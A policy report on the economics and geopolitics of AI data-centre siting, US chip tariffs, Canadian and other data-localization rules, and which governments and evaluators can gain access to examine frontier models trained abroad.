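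Computing equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, so cheap land or labour matters little. India's lower construction costs, for example, do not make up for its slower timelines. Export licences can rule out a site whatever its other advantages. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 and can pay for much of it from their own profits. Smaller developers often have to borrow, and a delay can make lenders renegotiate or withdraw.

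Payment processing and other urgent tasks need servers near the user, and sending large volumes of data over long distances is expensive (Reuters, *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad*, 2026). Companies also build data centres abroad for backup and to comply with laws that require data to be processed locally.

Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the UAE would use 34 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling, but 0.6 million if the chips were immersed in a cooling liquid. Companies can therefore build in a desert if they pay for the right equipment. Flooding and unreliable electricity are harder to overcome with engineering. More than a fifth of Bangladesh floods in an average year, and its AI policy does not address where data centres should go.

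Local opposition to data centres in the United States grew quickly in 2026. Bragg reports that voters across 13 states favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 ballot measures. *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power* (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2026) describes the reversal of Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had celebrated a $40 billion Google investment in late 2025. In August 2026, Abbott said that data-centre companies had "dug their own grave". Building abroad does not always avoid opposition. A proposed site in Queensland, Australia, with Anthropic as its main tenant, drew almost 600 public submissions, only two of which clearly supported it.

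### The Gulf after the war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran made physical security a serious factor in choosing data centre sites. It disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive, and some developers relaxed their rules on working on site. Iran's military publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Ordinary commercial insurance often excludes war damage, such as that from an Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data centre. The price of separate war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to an estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

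In their model, a data centre in the UAE was worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States before the war. With a six-month delay, more expensive construction and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment, it would be worth 1.7% less than the US one. A longer war, with a one-year delay and a 1% premium, would make it worth 7.8% less and rank the UAE sixth of the ten countries.

These scenarios may be too mild, because the quoted price of war insurance is 5% of the amount covered, five times the premium in the worse scenario. Owners may insure only part of a site, and prices may fall as the danger recedes. But a company that had to pay 5% a year on the full cost of a site would probably build elsewhere.

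### The US tariff on AI chips

Tariffs have so far had much less influence on where companies build. On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff under Section 232 on certain advanced chips and products containing them, effective the next day. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The tariff covers only logic chips, which do calculations, within set ranges of performance and memory speed.

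The exemptions matter more than the rate. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* lists them as:

- US data centres
- repairs and replacements in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- US start-ups
- consumer products
- civil industrial uses
- the US public sector
- any other use that the Commerce Department decides would strengthen the American technology supply chain.

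The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips passing through the United States, such as H200s on their way to China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

The data-centre exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report on the market for these chips by July 1, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff, but it had not published the report by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor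 Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). On December 4 Trump warned that companies without US plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. As of early December 2026, the narrow tariff and its exemptions still apply.

The proposed Section 301 tariffs on excess manufacturing capacity exclude semiconductors and IT equipment, according to a South Korean report by 안 (2026), *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*. The proposal leaves them out even though USTR criticises South Korea's memory chip industry in its finding on the country. Two companies, evidently Samsung and SK hynix, have more than 70% of the world market for the main type of computer memory.

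American factories could not replace the imports soon. SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package the fast memory that AI chips need, but it does not expect mass production until the second half of 2029. Its subsidiary Solidigm has scrapped plans for two factories in New York costing about $45 billion. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, links the decision to Washington's failure to approve equipment for the company's factory in China, whose sales would have helped pay for those in New York. The export controls thus undermined the kind of investment the tariffs are meant to encourage.

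### What a 25% duty would add to a 1-gigawatt site

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. This is a supplier's estimate, but $35 billion is 70% of the lower total, which matches the share for computing equipment given above.

If the owner imported all $35 billion of equipment and the 25% duty applied in full, it would pay $8.75 billion in duty. Electricity is the usual reason to prefer one country over another. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price 5 cents higher per kilowatt-hour would add $438 million a year. The duty would equal about 20 years of that extra cost.

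The duty might add less to the cost in practice. CCIA cites a World Trade Organization estimate that the United States imports 70% to 90% of its computing equipment, so the duty would not apply to all of it, and suppliers might absorb part of the cost.

| Assumption | Cost of the duty | Equivalent in dearer electricity |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment imported, buyer pays the whole duty | $8.75 billion | 20 years |
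| 70% to 90% imported, buyer pays the whole duty | $6.1 billion to $7.9 billion | 14 to 18 years |
| All imported, suppliers absorb 40% of the duty | $5.25 billion | 12 years |

Companies replace servers every three to six years, and would pay the duty again each time. Over six years, the more expensive electricity would add $2.6 billion, half the lowest figure in the table. A 5-cent difference is also large, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a US price of 7.5 cents.

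Their own model suggests a smaller effect. Scaling up their tariff result to a 25% duty paid entirely by buyers gives a loss of about $360 million for a 100-megawatt site, or $3.6 billion for a gigawatt. The figure is lower partly because it covers only servers assembled in Taiwan, and probably also because companies can deduct the duty from their taxable profits. Even so, the loss would equal that from about six months of delay and roughly double the UAE's pre-war advantage over the United States.

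### Why a duty without exemptions would push building abroad

Servers shipped from Taiwan to Finland or Canada never enter the United States, so its tariff would not apply to them. Without the data-centre exemption, the tariff would raise the largest cost of an American data centre but not the costs of its foreign competitors.

The tariff's effect would vary by country. A site in the UK takes about ten months longer to start than one in the United States, and by the Carnegie figures that delay would cost more than the tariff, so few companies would move there to avoid it. Finland and Canada are much closer to the United States in the ranking, so the tariff could lead companies to build there instead. Companies would also need enough power there, and Finland's grid already has more projects waiting than it can supply.

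A June 2026 CCIA study estimated that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity, Stan reports. CCIA's members would pay the duty, so the estimate is probably high. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* agrees on the direction of the effect, arguing that even moderate tariffs would act as a tax on American AI.

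Lutnick's plan could avoid much of this if the exemption for companies that manufacture in the United States covered TSMC and its customers. The exemption would then depend on what counts as a commitment to manufacture there, which would give the government a new way to bargain with each company.

### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On November 20, 2026, Trump told a White House news conference that the government would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", and admitted that he had not discussed the idea with officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said the administration would stop a project in Finland, apparently Google's $15 billion plan for three data centres and energy infrastructure.

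The announcement left out the rate, the start date and the companies affected. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) points out that it also left unclear whether the tax would cover sites that American companies only lease. If leased sites were exempt, a company could avoid the tax by renting a data centre built by a foreign developer.

The legal basis for a presidential tariff on computing power abroad is doubtful because only Congress can impose federal taxes. The tariff laws don't offer an obvious alternative, since they cover goods entering the United States, not servers in Finland. Emergency powers might let the president block some transactions, but not charge a tariff. Export licences look like the most practical tool. The withdrawn diffusion rule would have limited the share of their computing power that some US companies could put abroad.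 The Commerce Department could try to write a similar limit, though it would cap overseas computing power rather than tax it.

Australia wants American companies to build data centres there, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles responded that keeping all their infrastructure in the United States would make it vulnerable. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said Australia lacks sovereignty if one press conference in Washington can cast doubt on its AI plans.

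American critics see foreign sites as a way around domestic opposition to data centres. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, propose global partnerships, and Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, expects companies to look to Latin America. Earlier in the month, China's state-run Global Times argued in *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026) that American obstacles could force companies abroad and that China had the equipment and power to host them. US export controls make this unlikely for data centres that use advanced chips.

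The tax would also work against other American policies. The remote-access rule, issued four days before Trump's remarks, makes it easier for US companies than for local ones to equip data centres in South-East Asia. In the UAE, American companies were to receive four fifths of the chips. Both policies are based on the assumption that Washington gains influence when its companies run data centres abroad. If the tax drove those companies out, the host countries would still want compute and would look for other operators, some of them Chinese.

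By early December the administration had apparently taken no formal step to carry out the threat. The uncertainty could still affect decisions, because a company that starts a foreign data centre now would expect to run it for a decade or more.

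## Do trade disputes cause localization? Timing and cases

Companies weigh tariffs against electricity, delay and law when they choose a site. Governments in a trade dispute decide whether to pass rules that keep data and compute in the country. A rule passed after a tariff is not necessarily a response to it. Many localization rules are older than the disputes about them, and sometimes the rule started the dispute.

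### Three hypotheses

The simplest claim is that trade disputes lead governments under tariff pressure to adopt localization rules they would not otherwise have wanted. A weaker claim is that disputes speed up rules officials already wanted for security, surveillance or industrial reasons. Trade pressure could also reduce localization if governments drop rules to escape tariffs.

| Hypothesis | Timing | Wording | Exemptions |
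|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes cause localization | Nobody proposed the rule before the dispute, and it lapses after a settlement | Refers to the tariffs or to the country that imposed them | Suppliers from countries outside the dispute keep their access |
| Disputes speed up existing plans | Drafts or budgets come before the dispute, money and deadlines during it, and the rule survives a settlement | Gives the same security, privacy or industrial aims as the earlier drafts | Depend on the risk or the industry |
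| Trade pressure reduces localization | Governments withdraw or narrow rules soon after a threat | Promises not to discriminate or localize | Favour companies from the country applying the pressure |

Several Canadian provinces took American alcohol off their shelves in 2025 after President Trump imposed tariffs, as The Canadian Press reported in *Alcohol, 'Buy Canadian' policy flagged by U.S. as trade irritants* (2026). This is a clear example of a measure caused by a trade dispute, because the provinces acted soon after the tariffs and singled out American products. Few data or cloud rules are as clearly linked to a dispute.

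### What the counts can show

The OECD counted 92 localization measures in 39 countries in 2021, more than half of them introduced in the previous five years. Del Giovane and colleagues counted 96 in 40 countries as of early 2023. The net rise was only four, although American tariffs on China were in force throughout. But repeals may have offset some new rules, and both counts end before the tariffs of 2025.

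ITIF uses a wider definition, closer to ECIPE's, and its total for 2021 is much higher, at 144 measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. Svantesson argues in a 2020 OECD paper that the usual conditions privacy laws place on data transfers do not necessarily amount to localization. A country that copies the GDPR could therefore add to ITIF's total but not to the narrower count.

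The OECD also found that nine in ten measures in non-member countries combine local storage with a ban on transfers, compared with a third of those in member countries. The United States had tariff disputes with countries in both groups, so the gap probably depends more on how much control governments want over data at home than on tariff disputes.

None of these counts isolates the effect of a trade dispute. A statistical test would have to account for localization rules that cause disputes. India, for example, issued its payment-data order in April 2018, and American complaints followed. Because of such cases, disputes and localization would be correlated even if no dispute had ever led to a rule. The "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 also hit almost every country at once, which leaves few unaffected countries for comparison.

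A simulation summarised by ITIF (2025) estimates that local data storage requirements and bans on data transfers in every sector would reduce GDP by 4.63%. The simulation assumes the rules are in place, so it cannot explain why governments adopt them.

### Canada before the tariffs

Canada is the best test case because it is a close American ally that took several steps towards sovereign compute within two years, while facing some of the harshest American tariffs.

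The American complaints are older than the current dispute. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that wants more Canadian control over technology, notes in *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026) that the US government was calling Canada's decision to keep government email in the country a trade barrier more than ten years ago.

Ottawa also decided to fund domestic compute before the tariffs. It promised C$2 billion in its April 2024 budget. It announced the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy on December 5, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Data Centre Opportunities*. Trump first threatened Canada with a 25% tariff on November 25, seven months after the budget, so the threat could not have prompted the spending. The money included C$700 million for data centres and C$300 million for an AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of Canadian companies' computing bills,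 according to Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*.

In January 2025 the Canadian government said it would review its business with Amazon because the company had closed its warehouses in Quebec. *U.S. cites Canada's cloud sovereignty push as a trade irritant* (Smith, 2026) reports that officials concluded that relying on Amazon, the government's second-largest cloud provider, limited their leverage. Their concern about dependence did not arise from tariffs.

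### Canada during the dispute

Trump's first tariffs on Canadian goods took effect in March 2025. The same month, Ottawa opened the Compute Access Fund, which covered 67% of the bill for computing power from Canadian-owned providers or Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies, provided the infrastructure and data stayed in Canada. The fund was unlikely to be retaliation against American cloud companies, because it subsidised their sales too. In April the law firm Torys (2025) observed that cloud and AI services had not yet come up specifically in the tariff talks.

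Canada then made its clearest digital concession. Its digital services tax took 3% of large online companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the United States had requested formal consultations over it under USMCA in 2024 (VATupdate, 2024). Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, 2025, and two days later Canada said it would rescind the tax to keep negotiations going. Canada later rolled back a levy on streaming services, which the Canadian Shield Institute lists with the tax in *We Need a Digital Strategy for the Trade War* (2026). Trade pressure clearly worked on both measures, but neither governed where data or chips had to be located.

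Two months after dropping the tax, the government began work on a much stricter cloud rule. In August 2025, Shared Services Canada, its central IT agency, asked suppliers whether they could offer a "fully sovereign public cloud". The provider would have to process, transmit and store data only in Canada. Neither the provider nor its ultimate parent could be subject to foreign laws that let another government obtain the data without Canada's written consent. The request also ruled out companies that foreign law could force to interrupt the service (Shared Services Canada, 2025). The agency invoked a national security exception, which exempts these purchases from all of Canada's trade agreements. It has since said it will use one set of tenders only to fix critical security or sovereignty gaps quickly (CanadaBuys, *Request for Information*).

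The American complaint took about five months to become official. CCIA raised the plan with USTR in November 2025, and USTR's March 2026 report on trade barriers described it much as CCIA had. Six days later, Greer signalled that the issue would be a priority in the coming review of USMCA, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026).

Ottawa did not back down, and the AI strategy it published in June 2026 aims to reduce reliance on American technology companies (Djuric, 2026, *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*). In it, the government promises a public supercomputer and cloud infrastructure under Canadian governance.

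Trade talks collapsed that August. Canada walked away because American negotiators wanted a say in its future trade deals, Smith (2026) reports in *The 'red line' in U.S. trade talks that sets Canada apart*. That month Washington put 50% tariffs on a range of Canadian goods under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows extra duties on countries that discriminate against American commerce. Washington alleged that Canada did so through measures including restrictions affecting alcohol, dairy products and vehicles, according to Percival (2026), in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*.

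Canada retaliated with tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods, including networking equipment, electrical cabling and cooling systems. McLellan (2026) warns in *The trade war raises the stakes for Canada's AI sovereignty* that these tariffs could make data centres in Canada more expensive. They may therefore have discouraged companies from building compute there.

Ottawa also did not turn away American investors. On September 3, less than two weeks after the talks failed, 23 companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the government's principles for data centres. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*, the principles cover electricity prices and water use. Hislop (2026), in *Canada's Data Isn't Sovereign If Trump Can Demand It*, criticises them for not addressing who controls the data.

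In November the Canadian government promised to help domestic AI companies get 500 megawatts of sovereign compute, using tools such as guarantees to buy capacity. Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity, according to Scott (2026), *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. The 500 megawatts could be spread over several projects, which would suit inference and smaller training runs better than frontier training.

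On November 26 Ottawa enlarged the Compute Access Fund to C$1 billion and stopped treating foreign and Canadian providers equally. The fund now covers up to 80% of a bill from a Canadian-owned and controlled provider and up to 50% of a bill from a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary (McIntyre 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). At the maximum rates, a start-up with a C$1 million bill would pay C$200,000 if the provider were Canadian and C$500,000 if it were American. The American provider would have to charge 60% less than the Canadian one to cost the start-up the same.

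### Official reasons and outside inferences

Canadian officials have generally not cited tariffs as the reason for these measures. Shared Services Canada referred to "emerging challenges relating to digital sovereignty" and did not name the United States. In September 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney said a sovereign cloud would support Canada's competitiveness, security and independence, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa is talking about building a sovereign cloud* (2025). The ministry that runs the compute fund says Canada must keep control of capabilities critical to its interests.

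In early 2026, Alberta went further than Ottawa with a tender for its government's AI systems. According to Geist, the terms set Canadian ownership thresholds and exclude any provider subject to the CLOUD Act or an equivalent foreign law. The tender notice, Government of Alberta's *Sovereign Compute Environment* (2026), requires domestically controlled software and AI models on grounds of privacy, the confidentiality of records, public order and safety, and essential security interests.

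The reasons Alberta gave for its rule closely follow the exceptions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. Lawyers probably chose them with a possible trade complaint in mind. Officials have an incentive to describe a rule as a security measure whatever prompted it, so their silence about tariffs is weak evidence that tariffs played no part.

Commentators give the dispute a larger role. Smith writes that the trade war and Trump's threats to annex Canada by "economic force" had drawn attention to digital sovereignty months before the cloud request. ITIF, which opposes domestic ownership rules, accepts in *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) that American economic pressure on allies has made some of them reconsider their dependence on American providers. Geist sees the condition on parent companies as a direct response to the CLOUD Act. These are inferences from timing and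 wording, and all of them could be true.

### What the conditions reveal

The main alternative to trade disputes as an explanation for localization is fear of foreign legal access to data and of service cut-offs. The conditions in each localization measure are better evidence of its motive than the official reasons, because different motives call for different conditions.

A government worried about legal access would ask which country's courts can give orders to the provider, and that depends not only on who owns it. Geist (2026) explains in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* that the CLOUD Act can apply to a Canadian company with operations in the United States if its links there are sufficient and it controls the records. The federal cloud request fits this motive because it excludes providers according to the laws that bind them. It could exclude a Canadian company with a large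 American business, which a government seeking only to favour its own industry would not want.

The condition on interrupting the service is consistent with a fear of being cut off. USTR's complaint did not mention this condition, although it does not concern who can read the data. Tanner and colleagues found that export controls had made governments aware of the danger of losing access to essential technology and had encouraged them to build their own.

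The compute fund fits industrial policy better. Its definition of a sovereign provider requires Canadian ownership, decision-making, infrastructure and data storage, but not freedom from foreign law. Customers might still get the 80% rate for using a Canadian company that an American court could order to hand over files. The federal government's digital sovereignty framework acknowledges that a Canadian supplier does not guarantee protection from foreign courts.

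Alberta's tender combines both kinds of condition, so its motives are harder to separate.

If the Canadian government were retaliating, it would exclude American suppliers generally, and it has not done that. A separate federal tender for ordinary commercial cloud services is open only to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the notice on MERX, a Canadian tender website. The strict conditions apply to a small, sensitive part of government work.

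Canada also planned to become an "associated" country under the EU's proposed cloud law, according to a leaked draft statement for the October 2026 Canada-EU summit. Geist (2026) points out in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* that this would require Canada to keep its cloud market open to European companies and give them equal access to public contracts. If Canada accepted those terms, it would be moving away from American providers rather than reserving the market for Canadian ones.

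The evidence best supports the claim that the dispute sped up and hardened existing plans. The compute funding predates the dispute, and concern about where government data sits is more than a decade old. The dispute probably explains part of the change from equal subsidies in March 2025 to unequal ones in November 2026, although the June strategy called for Canadian control before the talks collapsed.

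A trade deal could further test whether retaliation explains Canada's policies. Canadian officials hope for a preliminary agreement around the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, and the talks centre on steel, aluminium and cars. If Ottawa kept its cloud conditions and the 80% rate after Washington lifted the tariffs, retaliation would look like a poor explanation. If it dropped them, the reason would be unclear, because Washington might have demanded the change.

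### Other cases

Most of the cases below come from places whose rules the US government has complained about, which makes a link between localization and trade disputes look more common than it is.

| Case | Trade dispute | Rule | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, data exports | US tariffs from July 2018 | In force June 2017 | National security and the public interest | Stricter |
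| India, payment data | US complaints after the order | April 2018 | Access for supervisors | Stricter |
| Turkey, public-sector cloud | US doubled its steel tariff in August 2018 | July 2019 | Information security | Stricter |
| France, cloud certificate | None over cloud at the time | March 2022 | Protection from non-EU law | Stricter |
| India, general privacy bill | None over the bill at the time | Withdrawn August 2022 | Too many proposed amendments | Looser |
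| El Salvador, credit records | US tariffs and talks in 2025 | April 2025 | USTR credits the talks, but the government was also courting technology companies | Looser |
| China, AI chips | US chip controls from October 2022 | August to November 2025 | Security of foreign chips | Stricter |
| EU, cloud for public bodies | US tariffs from 2025 | Proposed June 2026 | Public order and dependence on foreign providers | Stricter if adopted |

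Only China's chip measures look like a fairly direct response to a dispute, since both sides were restricting the same product. Turkey's ban came within a year of the steel tariff, but steel has no obvious connection to government files, so the sequence may be a coincidence. The EU's proposal followed the 2025 tariffs, but drafts with ownership rules had circulated since 2022.

France gives the clearest support to the rival explanation, that fear of foreign law leads to localization. It limited foreign ownership of certified cloud providers three years before Trump's 2025 tariffs, so that fear can be enough. Fear of foreign law explains Canada's timing less well. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, but Ottawa didn't propose its condition on parent companies until 2025, after tariffs and annexation threats had made an American order or cut-off easier to imagine. Trade disputes can therefore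 cause localization indirectly, by reducing trust in the other government.

Sanctions can have a similar effect. Russia tightened its rules on foreign hosting and cloud companies in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine had led to sweeping Western sanctions and the departure of many technology companies. Its general localization rules are older, but they also came after the first sanctions over Crimea in 2014. The order of events does not establish whether one caused the other.

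The evidence that pressure reduces localization is weaker than USTR suggests. Greer says the new reciprocal trade agreements are eliminating long-standing barriers. Public Citizen's Melinda St. Louis, who opposes the agreements, also argues in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026) that tariff threats have pushed governments into deals aimed at policies on USTR's list. El Salvador is the only government in the table that removed a location rule during talks over such a deal, and the rule was narrow. India dropped its broad requirement three years before it faced the 2025 tariffs.

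Trade pressure may have a larger effect that none of the counts can measure, because a government that has promised free data transfers may never draft the localization law it would otherwise have passed. Smith found that almost all the countries that made tariff deals with Trump gave Washington some say over their economic policies.

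## Who can examine a model trained in another country

Rules about where servers are located and who owns a cloud provider also affect who can check whether an AI model is safe. The United States has most of the compute suited to frontier training, so the models that regulators in Brussels, London or New Delhi want to examine will usually have been trained there by American companies. A data centre in the regulator's own country is of limited help, because the servers that answer users' requests hold little evidence about how the company built the model.

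### What an examiner needs

An examiner needs legal authority or the developer's consent, access to the model and its records, a secure place to work, and permission to share the results.

| What the examiner needs | How much location matters |
|---|---|
| Authority over the developer | It can come from the company's nationality, its sales in a country or its servers there |
| The model itself | Little, because an examiner can send prompts from anywhere and the developer can copy the weights |
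| Training records and staff | A lot, because both are usually at or near the company's headquarters |
| Users' conversations | A lot, because privacy and localization laws apply to them |
| Secure facilities | Some, because developers prefer examiners to work on the company's own systems |
| Permission to share results | Little, because it depends mainly on contracts and secrecy laws |

Black-box access, the simplest kind, means sending prompts and reading the replies. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders often get only black-box access and that the developer decides whether they get even that. During a remote test, the provider may also switch to a weaker version of the model when its servers are overloaded, or update the model, without telling the examiner.

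*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access and considers the middle one feasible for developers now. The top level includes white-box access, which had helped researchers find harmful behaviour in open models, but outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed ones.

Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can test those models. The training records are harder to get. China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored on the mainland to foreign law enforcement without approval, and a Chinese developer could cite it to refuse a European request for the records.

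### The EU AI Act's reach over foreign models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, no matter where the company is based or where it trained the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of a recent frontier training run, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

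The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, so it covers a chatbot that answers a user in Lyon from a server in Texas. It generally does not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own American offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during such internal use, long before release. The Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but only if they will offer the model in the EU.

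Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

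Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, access can include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners are testing. On paper, this is more access than any outside evaluator has negotiated.

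A company that refuses to provide documents or access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

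The European Commission's AI Office has no power to enter a data centre, whether in Texas or in Frankfurt. The Commission's leverage comes from its control over access to the European market, and a developer that would rather leave that market than hand over its weights can do so. Having compute in Europe adds little to the AI Office's legal authority, though it means a fined company has more property to lose.

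The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with developers and treats its formal powers as a fallback. It does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation or a fine under these powers by early December. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Act's rules on high-risk uses have been delayed to December 2027 and August 2028. This delay does not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

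Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough people. The unit that oversees the most advanced models is small, and a report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Washington's attitude may matter as much. The US Trade Representative already lists the AI Act as a trade barrier, and President Trump responded to an €890 million fine on Google by announcing a trade investigation. The Commission therefore has to expect a similar reaction if it fines an American AI developer.

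### Voluntary access in London and Washington

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department have no powers comparable to the EU's. They test the models that developers agree to show them. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Voluntary access can come earlier than access under EU rules, since a company can invite testers before it offers the model to anyone. But the company also chooses which versions the testers see, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

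American policy in 2026 has relied on the same approach. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a November paper, cites the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that would address independent evaluation in law.

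Private evaluators have had deeper access to AI models than most governments have. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their companies.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and length | Access | Limits on publication |
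|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
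| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with staff approved by OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about compute and training. Evaluators are meant to see this material and publish their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an early example. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic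 had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. Researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, will receive the full Transluce report, including the redacted parts. The published terms give no government the right to see those parts.

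Evaluators embedded with a developer work where its researchers and records are, so building data centres in India or France would not bring this kind of examination to those countries. A foreign government would get the public report but not the evidence behind it.

Hiring the same evaluators is one way around this, and METR already works with the UK institute and gives the AI Office technical help. But when the Commission appoints independent experts, the EU's implementing regulation tells it to weigh their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The agreements that give METR, Apollo and Transluce their inside knowledge could therefore count against them.

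### Cloud companies as a point of oversight

Governments could also learn about AI development from the companies that rent out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks to fight money laundering. A cloud company would secure its customers' models against theft, keep records of large users, verify some of what developers report to regulators, and cut off customers that broke the rules.

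Cloud companies already hold much of the necessary information. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the calculations the customer could have run. Network traffic and power use help distinguish training from inference. Few customers rent enough chips for a frontier training run, so the checks would affect few of them.

A cloud company has to look at a customer's code and data to tell which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that chips with isolated processing could let a customer prove such a fact without revealing anything else, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The approach is also weaker when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as at Google, or close partners, because both gain from a false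 report.

The United States began to build such a system under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 remote-access rule restores part of this approach for Chinese customers, but it does not require checks on customers from France or the United States.

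India has had a more general customer check since 2022. Its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, requires cloud companies to verify customers' names and addresses and keep them for five years, along with the dates and stated purpose of each rental. The rule is meant for investigating cyberattacks and sets no threshold for large training runs.

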